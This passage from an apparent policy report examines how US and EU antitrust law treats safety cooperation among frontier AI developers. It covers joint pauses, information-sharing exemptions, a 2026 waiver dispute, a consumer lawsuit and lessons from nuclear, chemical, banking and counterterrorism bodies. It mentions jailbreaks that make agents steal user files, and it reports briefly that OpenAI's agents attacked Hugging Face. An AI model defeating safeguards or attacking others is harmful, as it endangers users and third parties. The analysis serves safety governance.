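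Felstead assesses the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. Truly voluntary pauses raise little concern because there is no agreement, and legally required pauses do not violate antitrust law. A contract to pause carries a considerable risk of per se condemnation. The version with a shared auditor would still resemble a joint restriction of output, because one company's failed test would stop another company's work. But an independent auditor and objective tests would give the developers a plausible argument for the rule of reason. Courts have sometimes applied that rule to restrictions that a product needs in order to exist, such as the rules of a sports league. The analogy is weak for AI, because developers already sell frontier models without an agreement to pause.

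The promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with certain rivals and assist them raises a similar problem. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but Felstead points out that a rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. A safety motive would not protect agreements on prices or customers either. Two developers could not lawfully agree on a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research, or agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers.

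### Protection for joint research and standards

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint projects some protection from antitrust liability. Congress passed the first version in 1984 to encourage joint research and extended it to production in 1993. Courts must assess a qualifying venture under the rule of reason in cases under federal and state antitrust law. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. A plaintiff whose case was frivolous or in bad faith may have to pay the defendants' legal fees. The agencies publish the participants' names and a general description of the project in the Federal Register, but the results can remain secret.

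The Act covers experiments, testing, and the exchange of research information. Felstead thinks it would probably cover joint work on attack testing and on benchmarks for model robustness. The Act applies only to people who make or perform a contract, so an informal understanding between two laboratories might not qualify. It excludes agreements on marketing and distribution, and unnecessary exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices. It also generally excludes restrictions on the participants' other research, such as an agreement to slow training.

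In 2004 Congress extended the Act to standards development organisations. To qualify, an organisation needs open participation, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. It can then limit the damages it might owe by notifying the agencies of its work. But this protection does not cover the companies that take part. If employees of three developers used a standards body to exclude a competitor, the body might owe single damages and the developers triple damages.

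The hosts would therefore get different amounts of protection:

| Host | What it could use | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers with a testing contract | Rule of reason, and reduced damages if they notify | Any promise about when to release a model |
| Frontier Model Forum | The same protection for joint research | Talk about members' products and release dates |
| MLCommons | Its registration, in place since 2020 | Agreements outside the registered work |
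| Linux Foundation specification projects | Standards-body protection, if their procedures qualify | The companies that write the specifications |
| SAFA | Standards-body protection, if it admits other interests on fair terms | Its three founders, and any common limit on releases |

SAFA would probably not qualify if its founders wrote the standards alone, because three competitors with similar products do not represent a balance of interests. Opening the process to customers, smaller developers and academics would therefore have a legal benefit as well as a political one.

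### Letters and guidelines from the agencies

A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance. The department replies with a business review letter, in which it may say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. A favourable letter describes only the department's present intention and does not stop the FTC, a state or a customer from suing. Even so, a developer that has disclosed its plan and followed it closely is an unattractive target for a lawsuit. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions.

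The department has approved exchanges like the Forum's before. In a 2014 letter, it told the company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge TruSTAR, a platform through which companies could share reports of cyberattacks anonymously. The Forum or any of its members could describe its own exchange and ask for a similar letter. Felstead suspects that companies have not asked because the department might decline to answer, which would leave them more uncertain and draw attention to their plan.

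The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and do not appear to have replaced them as of early December 2026. They started a joint inquiry into replacements in February 2026. The blog post *The “Safety” Cartel* gives May as the end of the comment period, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the work was still under way.

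The old guidelines would have been of limited help to frontier developers. They included "safety zones", within which the agencies would normally not challenge a collaboration. One covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together would probably exceed the first limit, and an agreement among all the leading developers would leave too few independent efforts to meet the second condition. Under new guidelines, the agencies would have to assess frontier safety work by its content instead of its participants' market share.

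In a 2014 policy statement that is still in effect, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covers technical material such as attack signatures and ways to block attacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes it as a useful model for sharing flaws in AI models, but not for agreements about capabilities, release dates or the pace of development. Courts may find such a statement persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

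### The cybersecurity law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection because it is a real exemption from antitrust law. It allows two or more companies to exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat. It does not allow companies to fix prices, organise boycotts or exchange information about future competitive plans.

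The legal protection for sharing cyber threat indicators covers only some of what the Frontier Model Forum's members may share. Details of an attempt to break into a developer's computers are plainly covered. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent steal a user's files probably is too, since it defeats a security control. Coverage is less clear for a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a bomb, because nobody has broken into anything. A report that an unreleased model can help design a pathogen would hardly count as a cyber threat indicator.

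The Act lapsed on 30 September 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. A further renewal is unconfirmed, so the exemption may not cover new exchanges in December 2026. Exchanges made while the law was in force keep their protection. The Forum could continue without the Act by relying on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement, but its members would have less legal certainty.

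### European rules

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition by object (roughly comparable to the American per se category) or by effect. A company can defend a restriction if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. This defence is available in principle even for restrictions by object, but it rarely succeeds for them. Joint research by competitors is automatically exempt if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% and they avoid listed restrictions, such as limits on output. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines also favour voluntary standards that anyone can help write and that are available on fair terms. The rules on exchanging information are strict. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust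 At Scale* (2026), which discusses pricing software, reports that EU enforcers can act against coordinated conduct or an exchange of information without proving a formal agreement. An American waiver would not bind EU enforcers. The EU's top antitrust enforcer thinks competition in AI reduces its risks, to judge by Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

### Felstead's proposals

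Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most safety work between developers, including testing one another's models and sharing incident reports. In his view the problem is uncertainty, because a company may give up a lawful project to avoid the cost of defending it. He proposes two changes to legislation and two steps the agencies could take themselves:

- Congress could amend the research Act to allow pauses in development. Each pause would have to respond to a specific risk, such as a newly discovered capability, and follow a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process.
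- It could exempt the exchange of information about frontier risks, as the 2015 Act does for cyber threats. A draft bill by the Law Reform Institute would do this, while letting the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct.
- The agencies could write new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least promise to use the rule of reason.
- The Justice Department could encourage developers to ask for business review letters.

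The information exemption is the most convincing of these. It would cover warnings about biological risks, which the cyber law covers poorly, and it would not let developers agree to do less work. The amendment for pauses is much harder to write. Someone would have to decide when a capability was dangerous enough to justify a pause and when the pause should end, and the developers asking for the pause would hold most of the evidence.

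Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which may be the best existing route to a joint slowdown. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies that support national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general has to find that the purpose couldn't be achieved by an arrangement that restricts competition less. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Developers would need an administration willing to say that a slowdown supports national defence, but President Trump has promised not to hold AI back.

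### The waiver dispute of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 12 September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quotes this wording. Amodei's first proposal, placing outside evaluators in each company, needed no waiver because a developer could do it alone. The waiver mattered for common limits on how developers train and release models.

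OpenAI disagreed that a waiver was needed. Sam Altman said two days later that the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's Chris Lehane also saw no need for a waiver and compared the talks with Anthropic and Google to safety cooperation between airlines, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. Both companies could be right, since they may have had different kinds of cooperation in mind. Developers can discuss flaws and test methods without a waiver, but they would probably need one to agree to train more slowly.

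FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI. He said on 15 September, in a personal capacity, that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He meant that the leading companies were asking for rules that would keep out new competitors, and for permission to cooperate with each other. His Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, also rejected an exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argued that the law already allowed legitimate safety work. Lawmakers and smaller companies also raised doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

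The Justice Department was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cyber statement to cover AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern and said none had asked for one. This is awkward for the companies, because companies that find the law unclear would normally first ask the officials who enforce it. By 7 October, companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) describes a request for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond the safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

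Outside experts mostly opposed an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust specialists in November. The Chamber is a business lobby and the answers are unsigned, but most respondents rejected an exemption, and many wanted guidance or a prompt business review letter. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that, because of the 1978 engineers' case, even the rule of reason might not let a court balance safety against lost competition.

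The word "waiver" is also misleading, because the agencies can promise not to sue but cannot stop customers and states from suing under the Sherman Act. Only Congress can do that, or the president under a power that Congress has granted, such as section 708. Informal encouragement from officials is not enough. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to support petrol prices, despite their argument that federal officials had known about and approved of it. The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and they need to be as careful about competition law in those meetings as in any others.

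### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, and hope to represent other customers.

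The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's description of an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. They also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking the government for regulation. The law generally protects such lobbying, even when competitors do it together.

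The plaintiffs' hardest task will be to prove an agreement. Two executives can publicly endorse the same idea without promising each other anything. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down, since it had paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before Amodei published his essay. The plaintiffs would also have to show what their subscriptions would have been worth without the alleged agreement.

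SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take the claims against it to private arbitration. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate it. That decision was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had agreed on anything. The suit may well fail, but it supports Felstead's point that developers would still be open to private claims even if the agencies issued a supportive statement.

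### Safeguards at meetings

Companies can lower their antitrust risk considerably by controlling what their employees discuss. Before a meeting, an antitrust lawyer approves a written agenda and removes anything the technical task does not require. The lawyer usually attends and begins by reminding everyone of the forbidden subjects, which include prices, customers, costs, investment plans and release dates. If someone mentions one, the lawyer stops the discussion. An employee who hears a competitor's launch plans should object, leave and have the minutes record both, because a court may infer agreement from silence.

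After an exchange, each company should make its own decision and write down its reasons. If a developer delays a model because of a jailbreak that another company shared, a record of its own test results and its managers' decision would help show that it had not promised competitors to wait. The host should also have objective rules on who may join, because excluding a competitor from an exchange that everyone needs can itself harm competition.

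These rules are harder to follow in AI than in many industries. Companies often protect sensitive information with a "clean team", a few employees who may see a competitor's data but have no say over their own company's prices or products. At a frontier developer, the people who best understand a dangerous capability often also advise on whether to release the model. The company could have outside experts receive a warning, or keep the employees who receive it out of release decisions for a time, but either would delay its response.

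A neutral third party can spare developers from exchanging some information directly. Suppose six developers send their scores on a cyberattack test to an independent evaluator, which tells them only that two of the six models exceeded a danger level. Each developer learns that the risk is real, but not whose model is most capable. In 1996 guidance for health care, the federal antitrust agencies considered price and cost surveys safe if a third party ran them, the data were more than three months old, and each figure came from at least five providers, none supplying more than 25% of it. Six equal contributors would have met the numerical limits, but three-month-old data would be of little use for an urgent warning. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023.

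Aggregation does not work for jailbreaks, because a developer needs the actual text to test its model. Sharing information through a third party does not always make the exchange lawful, either. According to Mayer Brown, two US appeals courts recently treated whether competitors' private information was pooled as the key question in cases about pricing software. An evaluator that told each developer how fast the others were progressing could end up coordinating them, even if the developers never met.

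Non-disclosure agreements deal with misuse and leaks. A good one limits the material to named staff and permitted purposes, requires secure storage, and sets a date for returning or deleting it. It also helps the sender keep its legal rights in a trade secret, which depend on reasonable efforts to keep it secret. But it cannot make an unlawful agreement lawful or stop an employee from reporting a suspected crime to the authorities.

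### When courts or regulators demand the records

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and from outsiders such as a trade association, even if the documents are confidential. If the *Buist* case reaches that stage, the plaintiffs could ask for messages between the four companies and perhaps for the Frontier Model Forum's minutes. A judge can limit who sees these documents, for example to outside lawyers and experts, but any jailbreaks in them could still leak.

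Legal privilege protects requests for legal advice and the advice itself, so a lawyer's presence does not keep most of a technical meeting secret. A company can also lose the privilege if it shares its lawyer's advice with a competitor, unless the two have a common legal interest that the court recognises.

Regulators have similar powers. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions before anyone has filed a case. The blog post *Incumbent Advantage* claims that the FTC plans to send such demands to OpenAI, Anthropic and the testing organisation METR, as part of its investigation into how developers contain and disclose dangerous behaviour by AI agents. The claim needs confirmation, but the FTC can in principle demand an outside evaluator's files. If the evaluator has access to several developers, a single demand could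 cover its files on all of them.

Federal law protects some information that companies give to the government. The 2015 cyber law exempts threat indicators shared with federal agencies from public records requests. A 2002 law limits how security information about critical infrastructure can be used in civil lawsuits when companies submit it to the government voluntarily. It is doubtful that information about a flaw in a chatbot would qualify. Neither law gives general protection to the copy that a developer sends to another developer, so plaintiffs could still ask for it.

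Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to keep the relevant records, even if a non-disclosure agreement requires it to delete them, so deleting everything quickly is not safe. The four defendants in *Buist* probably have to keep their messages to one another about slowing down. A host can reduce the problem by collecting less and by storing jailbreaks separately from minutes and emails. A court deciding whether companies had agreed to slow down could then read the minutes without anyone copying the jailbreaks.

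## What happened when other industries tried these models

Other industries have run safety bodies and warning exchanges under the same competition laws, some of them for more than 40 years. It is hard to tell how much these bodies and exchanges changed how companies behave, because companies that join a safety programme differ from those that stay out, and accidents and pollution often fall for other reasons. The best evidence comes from the chemical industry, where US law has required plants to report their toxic emissions since 1987, so researchers can compare members of the industry's safety programme with non-members. The nuclear industry has a more impressive record, but researchers have almost nothing to compare it with.

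### Peer inspection in nuclear power

US electric utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to an account published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the utilities recognised that one company's actions affected them all. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015), by INPO's former chief executive, credits a strong leader, W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. By 2015, all 26 US utilities with nuclear plants were members. INPO is a 501(c)(3) charity funded by members' dues, and it does not lobby.

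About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experts on loan from other utilities visits each plant. They watch operators work, compare what they see with standards the members helped write, and give the plant a numerical grade. The report is confidential, but other utilities' chief executives learn how the plant did. They must all attend a meeting about the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, who chaired American Electric Power, told the publication that he always knew what was happening at his two nuclear reactors but knew less about his coal plants.

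A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium and reduce its coverage, according to slides published by CSIS. The utilities own the main property insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, so they pay for one another's accidents. Federal law also requires the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident does more damage to the public than the plant's own insurance covers.

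Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and a review by senior executives then strengthened its authority. INPO can now take a complaint to a company's board. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, it criticised the management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the company's top executives left in 1988. INPO's private criticism seems to have carried much more weight once the regulator had acted.

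The industry's record has improved since the early 1980s, when a typical plant ran at about 63% of its capacity and had about seven automatic shutdowns a year. Ellis reports that by 2014 the median plant was available to produce 92% of its maximum output. Automatic shutdowns had also become rare by then.

INPO's share of the credit is uncertain. All the utilities joined, so researchers have no non-members for comparison, and the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. From the late 1990s, deregulation and mergers gave owners a stronger financial reason to keep plants running, and economists have attributed a roughly 10% rise in operating performance to those changes. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

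A plant can run most of the time and still be unsafe. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had grown for years, and neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

Peach Bottom is therefore better evidence of how INPO works than industry averages. INPO's inspectors know the job, and their findings have force because an insurer, a company's board and a regulator can all act on them.

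The oil industry had a chance to copy this after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. *Safety is not proprietary*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, argued that the industry had to transform its own safety culture, in addition to the government improving its oversight. The commission recommended a private organisation to enforce high standards, and did not want the American Petroleum Institute to run it because the Institute lobbies for the industry. In 2011 the industry nevertheless set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the Institute, and companies can drill without joining the center.

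### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. All of the association's roughly 180 member companies had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

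The codes set no targets for emissions. A company had to reduce its waste, but it could choose how much and could start with office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In the programme's first decade, the association did not expel any member for falling short.

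In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough, using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, and subtracted the prediction from its actual emissions. A positive difference meant the plant was dirtier than others like it. If the standardised difference fell from one year to the next, the plant had improved compared with its peers.

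The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than average for their branch of the industry. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year on the standardised scale. This gap was small, about a ninth of the standard deviation in yearly improvement, but unlikely to be due to chance. A stricter comparison, which followed companies as they joined or left, also suggested slower improvement but was too imprecise to rule out that membership had no effect. King and Lenox had good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

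The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, and members' by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing critics' attention to the companies outside it. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

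They attribute the members' slow progress to the programme's protection of a shared reputation. A fishing community that agrees to catch less benefits only if the fish recover, but a chemical company benefits from Responsible Care as soon as the public thinks better of the industry, even if its own plants are as dirty as before. Membership could also act as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative, Terry Yosie, replied that the programme had replaced its old codes. Lenox thought public pressure and more efficient production explained most of the industry's progress.

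Later research on the period from 1988 to 2001 found worse results for pollution but better results for accidents. Economists who studied 3,278 plants estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Using a similar set of plants, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The programme may have reduced accidents because preventing them was already in members' interest. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while people nearby bear most of the harm from pollution.

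### What outside certification added

The association overhauled Responsible Care in 2002 and made outside certification compulsory, a requirement that took full effect in 2005. Until then, members could invite other companies and local residents to check their work, but sceptics considered this too informal, according to Chemical Processing's *Responsible Care Meets ISO*. Most members expected certification to improve performance, Quality Digest reported.

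Researchers have not found that adding third-party certification reduced members' emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) followed 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. These results do not rule out an effect, but a large average benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of the studies.

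The most likely explanation is that the auditors were checking the wrong thing. The American Chemistry Council's *Management System Certification* describes the certification of a company's policies and procedures. A plant can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set weak ones. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that the more successful programmes often combine outside checks with pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. Responsible Care added outside checks but still had no independent authority that would act on a bad result. INPO had such an authority in the NRC. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

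Responsible Care's results matter for AI because the White House Accord also relies on auditors who examine a company's internal controls.

### How banks share warnings

Members of an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) promise much less than members of INPO, since each decides for itself how to respond to warnings. The US government called for such centres in 1998, and financial companies launched theirs, FS-ISAC, the following year. It now has thousands of members around the world. Fees depend on a company's size, and higher tiers have traditionally included more services. For years, small institutions could register for free but received only the most urgent alerts.

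Members label their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams in many industries use to show how far a message may travel:

| Label | Who may receive the warning |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals to whom the sender gives it |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| Amber | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
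| Clear | Anyone |

The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. A recipient that ignores one mainly risks losing the other members' trust.

A bank can also submit a report anonymously, so other members learn how an attack worked but not which bank it hit. This removes much of the risk of sharing, since customers who hear that criminals have broken into a bank may move their money. Anonymity works because FS-ISAC has so many members that the details of an attack rarely reveal the victim.

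Free riding is a serious problem in such exchanges. The clearest figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free federal service through which computers exchange indicators, or technical signs of cyberattacks. In mid-2018, only six non-federal organisations were contributing indicators, although many more were receiving them. The number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Membership figures are therefore a poor measure of how well an exchange works if a few organisations supply nearly everything.

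FS-ISAC has closer relationships than the federal service and has its own analysts, so the federal service's figures may exaggerate FS-ISAC's problem. But FS-ISAC's largest members also wanted a smaller group, and in 2016 eight of the biggest US banks set up a separate centre, linked to FS-ISAC, to work more closely with one another and the government on threats to the whole financial system.

Regulators have helped FS-ISAC recruit members. In 2014 the federal agencies that examine banks recommended that institutions of every size take part, which gave bank managers a reason to join besides the quality of the warnings. But the agencies could not make a bank contribute anything useful. No controlled study appears to have established whether members suffer fewer or less costly attacks. FS-ISAC has lasted mainly because sharing costs little and exposes the sender to little risk.

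### The planned AI-ISAC

The United States has planned an ISAC for AI since July 2025 but does not appear to have launched one as of early December 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In February 2026, Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

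*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology sector's own centre, IT-ISAC, argues for using the channels that companies already have rather than creating new ones. This makes sense for ordinary cyberattacks that use AI, since a bank needs to hear about them from the same people who tell it about other attacks. It is less convincing for flaws in frontier models, because the Frontier Model Forum's members already discuss these flaws and most members of an existing ISAC could not fix them.

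The government has launched a different exchange, called Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, CNN, 2026) describes it as a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, following an executive order in June. Advanced AI models can find weaknesses in other software faster than its owners can fix them. Gold Eagle lets AI developers, infrastructure companies and the government confirm these weaknesses, remove duplicate reports and decide which to fix first. Participation is voluntary, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (Mondaq) notes that companies still have to consider how the exchange handles liability and confidentiality.

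Gold Eagle does not fill the gap that the AI-ISAC was meant to fill. A vulnerability that Claude discovers in a hospital's software belongs in Gold Eagle, but a jailbreak that makes Claude help attack the hospital is a flaw in the AI model, and other developers need to hear about it.

Two further problems could delay or weaken the AI-ISAC. First, the White House has left CISA out of public discussions of its AI task force, even though CISA has the government's closest working relationships with infrastructure companies, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Second, the companies want liability protection, but a new federal council for discussing threats to infrastructure lacks the protection that its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

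### A shared database of terrorist content

Sharing was even easier for the internet companies that wanted to keep terrorist propaganda off their services. In December 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of images and videos. The following year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to run the database and related work.

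When one company finds a terrorist video, its software calculates a hash and adds it to the database. The other companies compare new uploads with the hash, and each decides under its own rules whether to remove a match. They can do this without having to send one another the video, information about the user or details of how they found it. By 2020 the database contained about 300,000 hashes.

A mass shooting in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019 exposed the method's limits. The gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques live on Facebook. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video, blocking 1.2 million of them at upload. Users kept changing the video so it no longer matched, and Facebook added the hashes of more than 800 visually distinct versions to the shared database. GIFCT's members then agreed on a procedure for alerting one another during an attack,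 which they used that October after a shooting in Halle, Germany.

The Christchurch attacks also led to a change in GIFCT's legal form. Under pressure from governments, the companies announced in September 2019 that it would become an independent non-profit. In June 2020 it appointed its first executive director, Nicholas Rasmussen, who had run the US National Counterterrorism Center. The new organisation got its own staff and an advisory committee with members from governments, universities and civil society. Member companies continued to fund it and fill its operating board, so it still depended on the industry, though not on any one company.

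Human rights groups objected that outsiders could not check what was in the database. A hash is unreadable, so a researcher who sees one cannot tell whether it came from a recruitment video, a news report or a recording of a war crime. One mistaken entry can also cause many wrongful removals. Meta's Oversight Board examined a case in which Meta had added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to one of its own matching databases. Meta's systems then removed the cartoon wherever people posted it, and 98% of the 215 people who appealed won. A similar error in a shared database could affect users of several services.

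GIFCT responded by publishing yearly figures and commissioning a human rights assessment, which came out in 2021. It also widened its criteria, which had relied heavily on a United Nations sanctions list and so covered Islamist groups much better than far-right attackers. But the number of hashes measures only how much companies share, not how often they remove the wrong thing or whether terrorists recruit fewer people. GIFCT succeeded as an exchange because sharing took little effort, and its main weakness was the lack of outside inspection.

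### How frontier AI differs

Ellis doubts that other industries can easily copy INPO, and most of his reasons apply to AI. When the utilities founded INPO, they mostly served separate regions, so a Duke Power engineer who inspected a plant in Illinois was not helping Duke compete for that plant's customers. The plants used nearly identical technology, and their owners had few secrets to protect. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Google's next model would quickly learn commercially valuable things. AI developers will therefore need outside inspectors, such as the embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei has proposed, but few people outside the companies have the necessary experience.

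The small number of developers also has advantages, because six chief executives can meet in one room and none can claim not to have heard about a serious finding. But anonymous warnings will not protect a sender for long, since the other five companies may recognise a model from its behaviour. Peer pressure also carries more legal risk than it did among utilities, whose executives could tell a colleague to shut an unsafe plant without gaining many of his customers. AI executives who told a competitor to delay a model could end up in court because they compete for the same customers.

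Technology changes much faster in AI than in nuclear power. INPO could visit a reactor every two years and find much the same equipment, but a developer may replace its best model several times in that period. An AI inspection therefore has to start when a developer trains or substantially changes a model. Hash matching is also less useful for jailbreaks than for videos, because an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds.

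AI also lacks an agreed measure of safety. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's claims because a law had required every large plant to report the same figures since before Responsible Care existed. AI has nothing comparable, and grades such as MLCommons' depend on a changing reference. Even with good data, researchers could not repeat the chemical study with six developers, because one unusual company would change the result. They could more realistically follow each developer over time and compare, for example, how quickly it fixes flaws that others report. They would need records from before a body such as SAFA starts work.

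Some lessons still apply despite these differences. Outside sanctions matter most, because INPO had a regulator that could close a plant and Responsible Care had nothing similar. The US government has restricted a model's release, but it did so through export controls and informal requests. The NRC inspects plants under published rules, so a utility can usually tell what will get it into trouble. A developer that cannot predict when the government will intervene has less reason to follow a standards body's advice as a way to avoid intervention.

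Shared liability would be harder to recreate. AI developers do not insure one another, and a new mutual insurer would have few past losses to base premiums on. If developers created one, each would have a direct financial interest in the others' safeguards.

The chemical accident figures and the two exchanges also support the more optimistic conclusion that companies will cooperate without much enforcement when safety benefits them directly or sharing information does them little harm. Most warnings about jailbreaks probably meet one of these conditions. Delaying a profitable model to protect the public meets neither, and none of the four cases suggests that competitors would do it for long without someone who could force them to.

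## Which host suits which task

A host that passes on warnings well may be ineffective at enforcing limits, because companies have much more reason to resist limits. The table describes a typical host of each kind, and individual charters can differ.

| Model | Size and openness of membership | Decision rule | Confidentiality | Intellectual property | Speed | Enforcement | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
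| Contract between developers | Two or three companies, closed | Every party must agree | Strong | Each keeps its own | Fast once lawyers agree | Courts, if the contract is binding | Testing each other's models |
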